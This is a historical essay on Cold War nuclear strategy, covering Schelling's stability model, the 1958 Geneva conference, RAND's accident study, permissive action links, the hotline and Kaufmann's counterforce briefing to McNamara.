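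Schelling found that warning systems can make mutual fear grow. Radar can mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given amount of money, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If it fears an attack, it is sensible to act on weaker evidence, but this makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its enemy sees the greater danger and acts on weaker evidence too.

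Schelling supposed that each side keeps adjusting to the risk it currently sees, without predicting how the other will respond. The result depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose, using figures that are not Schelling's, that each side would run a 2 percent risk of attacking by mistake if it felt safe, and adds half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees in the other. Both risks start at 2 percent, rise to 3, then 3.5, and eventually settle at 4. If each side adds nine-tenths of a point instead, they settle at 20 percent. If each adds a full point or more, the risks keep rising. Schelling's condition for a stable outcome was that the product of the two reaction rates be less than one.

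"Stable" here means only that the risks stop rising, so two governments whose risks stay at 20 percent are in a stable but terrible position. Schelling recognized that both would be safer if they made their warning systems less sensitive together, but neither would do it alone. The best bargain would be to have no warning systems at all if the two governments were equally likely to launch a deliberate surprise attack, had to have identical systems, and valued peace more than winning by surprise.

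He didn't think they could enforce such a bargain. Inspectors can count radars but can't see how long a commander will wait to be sure, and the first proof of cheating might be a war. Schelling therefore looked for changes the other side could see. A country could reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or a rich country could pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who put separate padlocks on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

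This went further than anything in the basing study, because Schelling was proposing that the United States might gain by making the Soviet Union feel safer. The model shows that a spiral of fear is possible, but it doesn't show that one has ever started a war. As Jervis notes, the obvious historical case is the outbreak of the First World War, and historians still argue fiercely about it. Schelling also saw that greater danger might sometimes make a side more careful, if the enemy had become harder to surprise and a mistaken attack would therefore have worse consequences.

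### Where "stability" came from

Wilson traces the idea of stability to Schelling's training in the 1940s, though strategists have often treated it as following from the logic of nuclear weapons or from game theory. In that decade Schelling built models of the national economy in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes. In those models, extra investment raises incomes, people spend part of the increase, and the spending raises incomes again. The process settles down if each round is smaller than the last. Economists call the total effect the multiplier, and Schelling used the same word for the growth of mutual fear. He also tested for stability the same way, by looking at how two curves cross on a graph.

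Wilson finds no sign that Schelling had read RAND's 1956 report on protecting SAC, or that he yet understood the importance of a second-strike capability. Wohlstetter began using the word "stability" in a lecture in May 1958, the month after Schelling's first draft circulated. In September he wrote on a draft of his article that the balance was unstable, struck out the word, and then added that a stable equilibrium would take ingenuity to devise. Schelling began a year at RAND at the end of the summer and learned from Wohlstetter to distinguish first strikes from second strikes. By December he was defining a stable balance as one in which both sides have a second-strike capability.

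The evidence for the Keynesian origin of the mathematics is strong, since some of Schelling's sentences from 1946 and 1958 are nearly interchangeable. Schelling never saw a connection, even when Wilson asked him about it. In 2013, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he said instead that Wohlstetter's famous article had deeply influenced him, but Wohlstetter wrote it after P-1342.

Wilson's account explains the idea as a whole less well. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had written in 1954 that exposed bombers would make both sides trigger-happy, which is a good part of what strategists later meant by instability. Schelling added a way of thinking about the two sides as one system, and a word that made it easy to discuss. Wilson also argues that strategists then used the word mainly to justify plans they already had, but that is a separate question.

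### The Geneva conference

The American government had been looking for an agreement on surprise attack since July 1955, when Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats this "Open Skies" plan as a failed attempt at cooperation. But Schelling thought the idea behind it was new. Governments usually want to keep their military plans secret, but Eisenhower was suggesting that a country with no plan to attack should want its enemy to see that it had none.

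In July 1958 the Soviet Union agreed to a conference of experts on surprise attack. RAND wrote background papers for the American side and supplied some of its delegates. Wohlstetter helped direct the work and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, advised the delegation. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which prepared for the meeting, expected "discussions (not negotiations)".

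The conference opened in Geneva that November, with five countries on each side. The Western experts wanted to study the weapons an attacker would use, above all long-range aircraft and missiles, and how inspectors could watch them. The Soviet side offered observation posts at ports, railway junctions and highways, and aerial photography over part of Europe, but only together with troop cuts and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The Americans thought these were political questions they had not come to discuss. The Soviets had little reason to accept inspection by itself, because it would have shown the Americans how few long-range weapons the Soviets had and where to find them. The delegations never agreed on what the conference was about and went home in December.

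The preparations for the conference had more influence than the conference itself. To advise on inspection, the analysts had to decide what it should protect, and they chose each side's ability to retaliate. Schelling wrote two years later that attention to surprise attack had caused much of a widespread change in thinking about arms control. He reasoned that a missile that can hit only cities gives its owner no reason to strike first, while an accurate missile aimed at other missiles does. This led him to the odd conclusion that the United States should perhaps be glad if the Soviet Union had missile submarines that nobody could find. He thought the Navy had to keep searching for ways to detect them while hoping that no such ways existed.

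Jervis observes that early writers on arms control rarely said that the United States would be better off if Soviet forces were hard to destroy. Schelling came close to saying so. The idea would have been awkward to present to the Air Force, which was responsible for destroying those forces.

### Arms control without disarmament

The new thinking reached a wider public in the fall of 1960 through *Arms Control*, a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A private foundation in Wisconsin paid for it. That May, most of the contributors had discussed drafts with about forty other specialists at a meeting in which Wohlstetter, Rowen, Fred Iklé and Herbert Dinerstein, all of RAND, took part. Herman Kahn contributed an essay on the dangers of the arms race. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT who had been on the American delegation in Geneva, complained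 in the foreword that even the secret literature contained little of substance on limiting arms. Yet RAND and others had by then been doing military research on nuclear war for more than a decade.

Schelling's essay in the issue, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), separated arms control from disarmament by leaving open whether rivals should agree on more, fewer or different weapons. He pointed out that arms control might cost money, although officials still talked as if it could only save money.

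Schelling thought the two enemies shared several interests. Both would gain if neither had much to win by striking first, if false alarms were rarer, and if a third country could not drag them into war. Both could also save money by not buying weapons that canceled each other out. They did not have to trust each other to pursue these interests. Ancient rulers who hated each other had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass, and Schelling thought that two powers able to destroy each other's cities were in some ways exchanging hostages too.

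Schelling's proposals were similarly practical. If both countries wanted radar to reach farther, each could let the other build observation posts on its soil. If both wanted nobody ever to be confident of destroying missiles in underground sites, they could ban tests of large weapons before anyone had tried one on such a site.

Schelling also did not think an agreement had to be a treaty. By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time, without a signed agreement or rights of inspection. Each held back partly because the other would probably resume if it did not. Schelling counted this as arms control.

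He also acknowledged the difficulties. It took a good deal of analysis to tell whether a given weapon was stabilizing, experts would disagree, and the answer might change within a year. A satellite that warns of an attack, for example, can also find targets for one. And a proposal specific enough to analyze properly might favor one side too much for the other to accept.

Schelling developed these ideas at greater length with Morton Halperin, a young political scientist, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Jervis reads the book as resting on two propositions. The first is that hostile states have important common interests in military policy itself, where most people had assumed their conflict was sharpest. The second is that good arms control does not conflict with good military policy, because both should aim at preventing war. Schelling and Halperin wrote that almost every objective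 of arms control was also an urgent objective of national strategy.

The second proposition made arms control respectable to people who worked for the military. Schelling even hoped that it might "eventually enlist the support of the military services themselves". But the proposition was also the weaker of the two, because it holds if the services mainly want to prevent war but fails if they also want to win one, as SAC did.

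### Why more missiles might be safer

The model's most surprising consequence concerned the number of missiles. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles.

| Missiles the defender has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
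| 200 | Just over half | Just over 200 |
| 400 | Three-quarters | More than 800 |
| 800 | Seven-eighths | More than 2,400 |

If both countries have 200 missiles, one of them can get a first-strike capability by hiding a few extra. If both have 800, a country needs three times as many as its rival to get that capability, and it would be very hard to build that many in secret. A treaty that allowed larger forces could be easier to accept than one that allowed only small ones, because a country would gain little by cheating.

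Schelling admitted that the calculation was too specialized to be a strong argument for an arms race. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot see which missiles survived and fire at them again, and that each missile carries one warhead. If a single missile carried several accurate warheads, it could threaten several enemy missiles, and large equal forces would no longer protect either side in this way.

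### The case for getting rid of the weapons

People who wanted disarmament had a serious objection to Schelling's proposal to make nuclear forces safer from attack, because safer forces might last longer. Wiesner wrote in the foreword to Daedalus that the Soviet Union had matched each American advance, leaving both countries with more destructive weapons and no defense against them. They already had enough nuclear explosives to kill each other several times over. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm went further in the same issue and argued for unilateral disarmament.

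Schelling had himself asked whether governments could perfect each side's power to retaliate massively and call this a step toward ending the threat of massive retaliation. He was inclined to think they could not, and that it was better to admit they were settling for mutual deterrence. They might have nothing better to replace it with, but they could make it less likely to break down.

He also doubted that disarmament would remove the problem. A disarmed world would probably need an international authority with weapons of its own. That authority might be vulnerable to surprise attack or unable to agree on using its weapons when someone broke the rules.

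This was a good reply to anyone who thought that every reduction made war less likely. But the disarmers were also concerned with what would happen if deterrence failed, and on that question they had the stronger argument. Schelling's arithmetic covers only the chance of war, so we can't conclude from it that larger forces reduce that chance enough to justify the extra damage they could do.

### From Cambridge and Santa Monica to Washington

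Robert Levine writes in RAND's anniversary volume that much of the work of redefining arms control took place at RAND in Santa Monica and in a faculty seminar that Harvard and MIT ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Analysts moved between the two. Schelling, who was a Harvard professor by 1960, and Halperin each spent a year or more at RAND. Brodie and Wohlstetter took a large part from Santa Monica, as did Rowen, Hitch, Hoffman, Iklé and the economist Alain Enthoven. The last five later held posts in the Defense Department.

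RAND's contribution was real but hard to separate from that of the universities. Schelling wrote his first model in London and his best-known essay on arms control at Harvard, for a foundation-funded journal issue. His colleagues at RAND knew what made a bomber force vulnerable, and they gave his general idea its practical content. The Air Force had paid for that knowledge to protect its bombers, but the analysts could also use it to propose arrangements with Moscow that the Air Force had not asked for.

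*Strategy and Arms Control* grew out of a Harvard-MIT summer study and discussions in the faculty seminar. Within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, copies had gone to many members of the new administration, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. Some of them already knew its ideas well. Rowen, Hitch and Enthoven had come to the Pentagon from RAND, Wiesner became the president's science adviser, and Paul Nitze, who took a senior Pentagon post, had attended the conference on the *Daedalus* drafts.

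That summer, the White House asked Schelling and other outside consultants for something quite different, advice on what nuclear weapons could do in the crisis over West Berlin. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had demanded in June that Western forces leave the city, which the United States could not defend with conventional weapons. Kennedy took Schelling's paper with him for a weekend in July. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use a few of them to frighten the Soviet leaders with the risk of a general war, not to win a battle. Nitze doubted that anyone could control this. If the Americans used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided to seize the advantage of a first strike.

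In P-1342 Schelling had looked for ways to reduce the risk of a war that nobody intended, but now he proposed raising that risk on purpose. He did so partly because of American commitments to allies. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, an American threat to start a nuclear war over Berlin is hard to believe. Jervis cites the strategist Colin Gray, who concluded that the United States could not accept that much crisis stability. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of nuclear war instead of a certainty, since a limited clash might get out of hand even if neither government wanted it to. Such a threat works only if the danger is real. This was an idea for gaining advantage, though Schelling reached it through much the same reasoning about mutual fear.

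The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in September 1961, was a more natural fit for Schelling's work on restraint. Senator Hubert Humphrey, one of the agency's main supporters, had written an article for the Daedalus issue about how the government should organize itself for arms control. His long campaign in the Senate probably did more to create the agency than RAND's writing did. The first director, William Foster, had led the American delegation at Geneva in 1958, and Iklé ran the agency in the mid-1970s.

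The agency's name combined arms control and disarmament, which Schelling had tried to separate. The law also defined them jointly, as limits and other measures under international agreement, which left out the unwritten understandings he had found so promising. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing at the start of that month.

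## Accident studies, weapon locks and the hotline

Schelling's model of mutual fear assumed that each government might attack by mistake, but it didn't cover how the mistake would begin. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, was studying one possible cause, the explosion of an American nuclear weapon without orders from anyone in authority. He worked with a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, and a statistician, Albert Madansky, and RAND issued their study that October as research memorandum RM-2251.

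Nobody in the Air Force wanted an accidental nuclear explosion, so Iklé did not have to persuade his sponsor to adopt a new goal. The disagreements were about how likely an accident was and how much readiness the services should give up to prevent one.

### Weapons that were always complete

In early American bombs, the nuclear material was in a separate capsule. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, kept the capsules until the president released them, and a bomb that fell or burned without its capsule could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the mid-1950s the weapons laboratories developed "sealed-pit" weapons, in which the nuclear material was permanently enclosed in high explosive. They also contained batteries that stayed inert until an electrical pulse activated them. The weapons needed little maintenance and were ready almost at once, which suited bombers on alert. But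 because each weapon now held everything needed for a nuclear explosion, its safety depended largely on switches.

Air Force officials were worried about weapon safety before RAND reported. Donald Quarles, the Air Force secretary, had once run Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the weapons' electrical systems. His concern led to a board of officers, which examined 14 sealed-pit projects in early 1957 and made 18 recommendations. The Air Force then formed its own safety group. In January 1958 the group's review of a missile warhead included a standard warning that anyone who knew the circuits and had a handful of equipment, a little time and the intent could detonate it. The group regarded guards as the main protection.

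### Estimating a risk that has not happened

When Goldstein and Miller wrote *Accidental War* in the early 1960s, no American weapon had caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but it was hard to know how reassuring this was. They wrote that the subject had no experts, only students with more or less vivid imaginations who read the newspapers and RAND's reports. Some of these students were almost complacent, while others pointed to 50 known weapons failures, none of which had led to a nuclear detonation.

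RAND approached the problem with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising an initial belief as evidence comes in, according to Fluxus Foundation's *A History of Bayes’ Theorem*, which summarizes a popular book by Sharon McGrayne. A simplified example, which is not RAND's, shows what the theorem can do when the event has never happened. Suppose we know nothing about the chance that a weapons accident causes a nuclear explosion, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n accidents without an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in the next m accidents is

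m / (n + m + 1)

If we start with no knowledge of the risk, then after 50 harmless accidents the chance of an explosion in the next 50 is 50/101, or about one half. But an engineer might trust the switches as much as if she had already seen 1,000 other harmless accidents. For her, n is 1,050 and the chance is about 5 percent.

Fifty accidents are too few to show which of these starting beliefs is right. The example does show that a clean record can't justify an estimate of zero, and that the danger grows as more weapons go on alert and have more accidents. This was useful to an Air Force that was putting more weapons on alert, although it couldn't establish how large the risk was.

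A 1957 Sandia report started from the assumption that accidental nuclear detonations could be allowed to kill about as many Americans per year, on average, as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did, as Hellman explains in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. If such disasters killed 500 people a year and one nuclear accident would kill 100,000, the country could accept one accident every 200 years. With 5,000 weapons, each could have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of exploding by accident.

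A target like this gives engineers something to design for, but Hellman was careful not to endorse the assumption behind it. Engineers in the 1950s also warned that such figures usually covered only the bomb or warhead, not the whole weapon. The comparison with hurricanes also fails if an accidental explosion might start a war. Estimating the risk remained a problem after the Cold War, and a much later RAND paper on inadvertent nuclear war found that the United States still did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing that risk.

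### What Iklé recommended

The safeguards did not depend on an exact estimate. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of environmental sensors. These sensors keep the arming circuit open until the weapon experiences something that happens only in real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. They protect against a technician connecting the wrong wires in storage, but not against a crew launching the missile without orders.

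A lock deals with that second problem, because the crew cannot arm the weapon without a code that someone else holds. Iklé also remembered recommending that two people always be in charge of critical controls, so that a disturbed person could not act alone. In 1958, for example, a sergeant who maintained nuclear weapons threatened to fire a pistol at a bomb in a suicide attempt, and his supervisors talked him out of it. Realtime1960s' *Defense Department Orders Precautions* reports that the Pentagon confirmed the incident only in November 1962, when it ordered all the services to screen such personnel strictly.

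Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) quotes Iklé's recollection that RAND then sent him to brief the Pentagon, where LeMay, by then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, heard of the study. By Iklé's account, LeMay cut through the bureaucracy and ordered his staff to carry out every recommendation.

The story is probably partly true. LeMay cared about discipline and procedure, and the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the two-man rule to the late 1950s. But Sandia was still recommending that rule in October 1961, so it cannot have been standard everywhere. Coded locks came later. LeMay may well have ordered his staff to pursue them, but in the summer of 1962 the president was still deciding whether to buy them for the weapons in Europe.

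### Who was responsible for the locks

On environmental sensors, RAND's memorandum RM-2251 mainly supported work that Sandia's engineers had already begun. In 1955 Don Cotter, a division supervisor there, was arguing for a switch that would close only when a bomb was on its way to a target. After the Air Force safety group's warning of January 1958, another Sandia engineer, Bob Peurifoy, put a pair of such switches into the warhead for the Atlas, Thor and Jupiter missiles. Iklé was in touch with Carl Carlson, who was preparing the weapons laboratories' first joint study of nuclear safety, so advice may have passed in both directions.

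Even this modest device annoyed some military officers. An Army officer working on Jupiter feared that the switches might interfere with the warhead as it re-entered the atmosphere, and Sandia had to turn them around so that they worked during launch instead. When Sandia's staff called the sensors "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off. The National Security Archive (2022) recounts this from a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia official.

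An accident in January 1961 supported the engineers' case better than any probability estimate did. A B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence on the way down. Sandia's reports, published by the National Security Archive, conclude that it did not explode because its arming switch was set to "safe".

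The push for coded locks came mainly from a separate concern about who controlled American weapons at allied bases in Europe. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described to the president a fully armed aircraft on a German runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

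Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of weapons on allied aircraft, according to documents described in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. After reading the committee's report, Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to NATO allies and commissioned studies of how to control them. Sandia began an urgent program to develop coded locks. Its October 1961 safety report recommended the locks to prevent deliberate, unauthorized use, along with measures against equipment failure, damage from fire or a crash, and human error.

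Iklé therefore deserves more credit for locks than for sensors, since he proposed locks three years before that report. But the political pressure came from the committee and the lock itself from Sandia, and worry about allied custody of the weapons would probably have led to something similar without RAND.

### The order of 1962 and the resistance to it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough for their job. The objection was serious because a lock that fails to open, or a code that arrives too late, can disable a force as surely as a Soviet attack, and RAND had spent years warning that the force might not be able to retaliate. Sandia's engineers had first called the devices "prescribed" links. The new name, "permissive action links," was a small concession to the military, to whom it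 sounded less restrictive.

On June 6, 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buy suitable devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those it had not yet sent there. His order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), covered weapons for both American and allied forces. He had chosen one of several alternatives from a memorandum Wiesner sent him a week earlier, and he noted that the AEC would need a supplementary appropriation to pay for the devices.

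Fitting the locks took years after the order. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* shows that the government gave the project the highest national priority in March 1963. That August, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on fitting locks to the Air Force's main land-based missile until a feasibility report was ready. As late as 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that several kinds of short-range weapons still had no locks.

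The military didn't always use the locks it installed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the launch checklist required Minuteman crews to confirm a code of eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile. Both statements can be true, since nobody has launched a Minuteman in war. If Blair is right, the Air Force accepted the locks but kept its missiles ready to launch by making the code useless.

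### The idea of a hotline

Weapon locks and sensors make accidents rarer, but Schelling was more interested in how governments respond to them. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published his article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* in September 1960, and *Air Force* magazine reprinted it that December. Schelling's (1960) main point was that "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident is dangerous because a frightened government may think it has no time to find out what happened.

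This changes what counts as a safe force. Critics of airborne alert, in which some bombers are always flying, said it made accidents more likely. Schelling was willing to suppose they were right. But he argued that with some bombers safely in the air, the United States could take longer to decide what an ambiguous warning meant, and the Soviets had less reason to fear a hasty American attack. A force could therefore have more accidents and still be less likely to start a war by accident. However, Schelling gave no way to weigh more accidents against calmer decisions.

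Schelling also thought the two governments should be able to reassure each other. After an accident, one could tell the other what had happened and ask it not to act until the situation was clear. If both had put their forces on full alert, each might be afraid to stand down first, so they would need to negotiate a schedule for standing down together. Each might also invite observers to its bases on terms it would never accept in normal times. He called for "facilities for quick negotiation", but did not propose a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

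Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, wrote an open letter to the American and Soviet leaders before a meeting planned for June 1960 in Moscow. He asked for a 24-hour telephone line with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war. *Parade* reached far more people than the *Bulletin*, and *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* gives Gorkin's three-year campaign part of the credit for the hotline agreement. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, traces earlier, unsuccessful proposals back to 1958.

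The evidence for Schelling's personal influence on the hotline is thinner than his reputation suggests. The article shows that he was thinking about emergency communication in 1960, and by the following year he was advising the Kennedy administration. He later recalled chairing a government committee in 1961 on war by accident, miscalculation and surprise attack, which would have given him a good channel for the idea. He gave some credit to Peter Bryant's thriller *Red Alert*, which he thought had made officials more aware of the need to talk directly. In the novel, a rogue SAC general tries to start a war and the two governments bargain at the last minute to stop it. Schelling quite likely contributed to the hotline, but the claim that it was his idea rests mostly on recollection.

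### What the Cuban crisis changed

The United States had proposed better communications before the crisis. *Hotline*, a treaty history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a disarmament program that Kennedy presented to the United Nations in September 1961. The program included a commission to study the risks of war, including "failure of communication". In April 1962 an American draft treaty proposed rapid and reliable links among heads of government and with the UN secretary-general. Both proposals were part of plans for general disarmament that had little chance of acceptance.

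In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba while relying on slow messages. One message from Khrushchev took more than 12 hours to process, according to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013). Two months later the United States included a direct link in a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in April 1963. By Miller's account, after years of fruitless arms talks, the crisis suddenly made an old proposal seem appealing and feasible to the leaders of both countries.

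The two governments signed the agreement on June 20, 1963. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes its purpose as speeding up communication and preventing accidental nuclear war. The first link used Teletype machines rather than a telephone. Neither government could use it to verify that a message was true, and one planning a surprise attack could have used it to lie. Schelling's observers would have provided better evidence, but they would also have seen more than either government wanted to show.

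### Why these measures were easier to accept

Neither the locks nor the hotline required anyone to give up weapons. Kennedy's order put at least part of the cost of the locks on the AEC's budget instead of the armed services', and the hotline's teleprinters and cable cost very little compared with a wing of bombers. The hotline also revealed nothing about Soviet forces, unlike the inspection the Soviets had resisted at Geneva in 1958.

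The United States could also benefit from locks even if the Soviet Union did nothing, because an American bomb that exploded by accident would most likely kill Americans or their allies. The Soviets benefited too, because they had less reason to fear an unauthorized attack. Locks were therefore close to a unilateral stability measure. The hotline needed Soviet cooperation, but an American president could use it without trusting the Soviets to comply with any arms limit.

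Safety measures could help the services keep more weapons ready in more places. When Khrushchev complained about American bombers on alert, SAC publicized its "Fail Safe" system, which Time described as a safety catch on a hair trigger. SAC had its own reasons for wanting to look safe, since the public was more likely to tolerate the alert if it believed that one aircrew could not start a war. Locks may also have made it easier to deploy weapons in Europe. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to the allies because nobody controlled them properly, and his June 1962 order on locks covered weapons that had yet to be sent.

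The resistance was strongest where safety measures might reduce readiness. For a long time, the Navy insisted that a ship's commander hold a removable part of each nuclear weapon until the decision to fire, but this was unacceptable for submarine missiles because it would delay their launch.

Schelling wanted forces that could wait, partly so that a frightened government would not attack by mistake. But in the same article he argued that a country whose forces stayed under control for hours or days could fight more deliberately. It could strike the enemy's weapons, spare enemy cities for the time being, and threaten them to force a surrender.

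## The counterforce briefing and McNamara's retreat from it

Around the time Schelling was writing about sparing an enemy's cities in order to threaten them, William Kaufmann, a political scientist at RAND, was developing much the same idea into a briefing for the Air Force. He proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should attack Soviet forces, leave Soviet cities alone at first, and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy the cities later. Robert McNamara heard the argument within weeks of becoming secretary of defense in January 1961. He made it official policy and defended it in public, but by the end of 1963 he was moving away from it, partly because the Air Force was using it to ask for more missiles.

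### How sparing cities might end a war

Kaufmann was reacting to the war plan McNamara inherited. Before Eisenhower left office, the military had combined its separate nuclear plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Kaufmann recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor William Kaufmann* (1996) that the first version, SIOP-62, had two options, striking first and striking second. Either way, SAC would drop everything it could on targets in Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and China.

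A Soviet leader who had just lost his cities would have little reason to spare American ones. In an invented example, the Soviets attack American bases and are left with 100 weapons, while the United States has 300. If the United States fires all 300 at both bases and cities, any Soviet weapons that survive will probably land on American cities.

Under Kaufmann's approach, the United States might fire 150 weapons at Soviet bases and destroy 70 of the 100 Soviet weapons. It would keep the other 150 in submarines and silos, where the Soviets could not destroy them. The Soviets could still kill millions of Americans with their last 30 weapons, but they would then lose their own cities, which the first strike had spared. The president could then offer to stop the war on terms that favored the United States.

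Kaufmann said the usual estimate was about 100 million American deaths if the Soviets attacked cities. The estimate fell to "a terrible ten million" if they avoided cities and the United States had some civil defense.

The argument depends heavily on how the Soviets respond. They would have to realize that the Americans were sparing their cities, even as warheads hit nearby bases and fallout drifted over the population. Someone in Moscow would have to be alive and able to order a halt. And leaders who saw their force shrinking from 100 weapons to 30 would have to hold on to the rest rather than fire them for fear of losing them too.

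Another problem was that a plan for hitting Soviet forces in retaliation, like SAC's plan in 1954, would work better as a first strike, even if nobody meant it as one.

### From Brodie to Kaufmann

The idea of sparing cities was about ten years old. In the early 1950s, while advising General Vandenberg on targets, Bernard Brodie had suggested that Soviet cities might be more useful as hostages than destroyed, since the threat to destroy a city works only while the city still stands. In 1946, before he came to RAND, Brodie had written that the main purpose of the military must now be to avert wars. Austin Long, who quotes that passage in a 2008 RAND history of deterrence research, thinks it set the tone for what followed.

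Kaufmann's contribution was mainly the idea of holding back from attacking cities. The Air Force had already arrived at the idea of targeting military forces with little help. General Nathan Twining, its chief of staff, said in February 1954 that it could now aim "directly to disarm an enemy rather than to destroy him", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005). Even SIOP-62 was largely a plan for attacking military forces. An official history obtained by the National Security Archive describes an early critic who questioned the "essentially counterforce character" of its targeting.

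By the late 1950s the Air Force needed good arguments for counterforce, because the other services had a cheaper proposal under which the country wouldn't need most of SAC. In 1959 the Navy argued that the country only had to be able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centers, and that 45 Polaris missile submarines would provide nearly all the force this required. General Maxwell Taylor, who had recently retired as Army chief of staff, thought a few hundred missiles and a shrinking number of bombers would be enough.

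RAND's analysts had their own reasons for rejecting minimum deterrence, as Wohlstetter's article showed. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a 1959 critique of the theory, described counterforce and defenses as key parts of a posture for fighting a general war. Kaufmann's briefing came out of RAND's work on the Strategic Offensive Forces Study for the Air Force.

Kaufmann was especially concerned about whether anyone would believe American threats. He had become known for criticizing massive retaliation, and he thought the attack in SIOP-62 was so horrifying that a president would find it extremely hard to order. European allies were increasingly worried that the United States would not use nuclear weapons to defend them. A president might be more willing to order an attack that avoided cities, so threatening that kind of attack might be a better deterrent.

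Kaufmann later recalled that General Thomas White, then the Air Force chief of staff, had to approve the audiences for this argument. This shows the sponsor's power more clearly than any of RAND's disputes over money. The Air Force could control who heard an analyst's conclusions without dictating them. An analyst with an equally good briefing on why the country needed fewer bombers would have needed the same general's permission to present it.

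The generals disagreed about counterforce. LeMay, then the vice chief of staff, was sympathetic and put Kaufmann on several boards, where the other generals ignored him. Power, who commanded SAC, was bitterly opposed. Kaufmann suspected that Power objected less to the idea than to a civilian telling him that the way he had bombed Japan was the wrong way to fight in the future.

### McNamara's first two briefings

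McNamara heard the case against relying on counterforce first. On January 26, 1961, members of the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which carried out studies for the Pentagon, briefed him on WSEG-50, a report they had finished a month earlier. According to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, WSEG-50 found that counterforce alone did not seem to be a "high confidence measure" for keeping damage to the United States below unacceptable levels, even if the United States struck first. It also found that, barring a major technological breakthrough, each side should be able to keep a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralize.

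The group called this a "nuclear stalemate". It recommended a force that could clearly do great damage however a war began, and local forces that could meet local aggression without turning it into a general war.

In GBH's *Interview with William Kaufmann, 1986* (1986), Kaufmann describes meeting McNamara in February and explaining counterforce targeting to him. McNamara soon adopted the idea.

The two briefings disagreed less than they seem to. In the example with 100 Soviet weapons, WSEG argued that the last 30 could still do unacceptable damage. Kaufmann would have replied that the damage depended on where the Soviets fired them. WSEG's conclusion was better supported because it rested on estimates of what weapons could do, while Kaufmann's also required a guess about what frightened people would do in the middle of a nuclear war. But Kaufmann offered a president advice on what to do if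 deterrence failed, while WSEG offered little.

McNamara drew on both. In his first review of the defense budget, published by the Office of the Historian, he wrote that deterrence depended critically on America's ability to strike back after a Soviet attack on its retaliatory forces.

### The RAND recruits

Several people from RAND were already at the Pentagon or about to join it. Charles Hitch became comptroller, in charge of the budget. Alain Enthoven, who was about 30, worked on systems analysis and later became the deputy assistant secretary responsible for it. Henry Rowen, in his early thirties, took a senior post in international security affairs. Kaufmann remained a consultant and speechwriter. Wohlstetter turned down a job but advised his friends.

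Brodie, who had stayed at RAND, gave a rather sour account of their influence four years later. Henry Kissinger and others had attributed McNamara's ideas to RAND, but Brodie (1965), in *A Review of William W. Kaufmann's The McNamara Strategy*, thought they should have attributed them to a small group of people who used to work there. Wohlstetter led the group, which Brodie found unusually close-knit and somewhat cut off from the rest of RAND. He described Hitch as a friend of the group with mostly different interests. He also wondered how many of the words Kaufmann quoted from McNamara were originally Kaufmann's.

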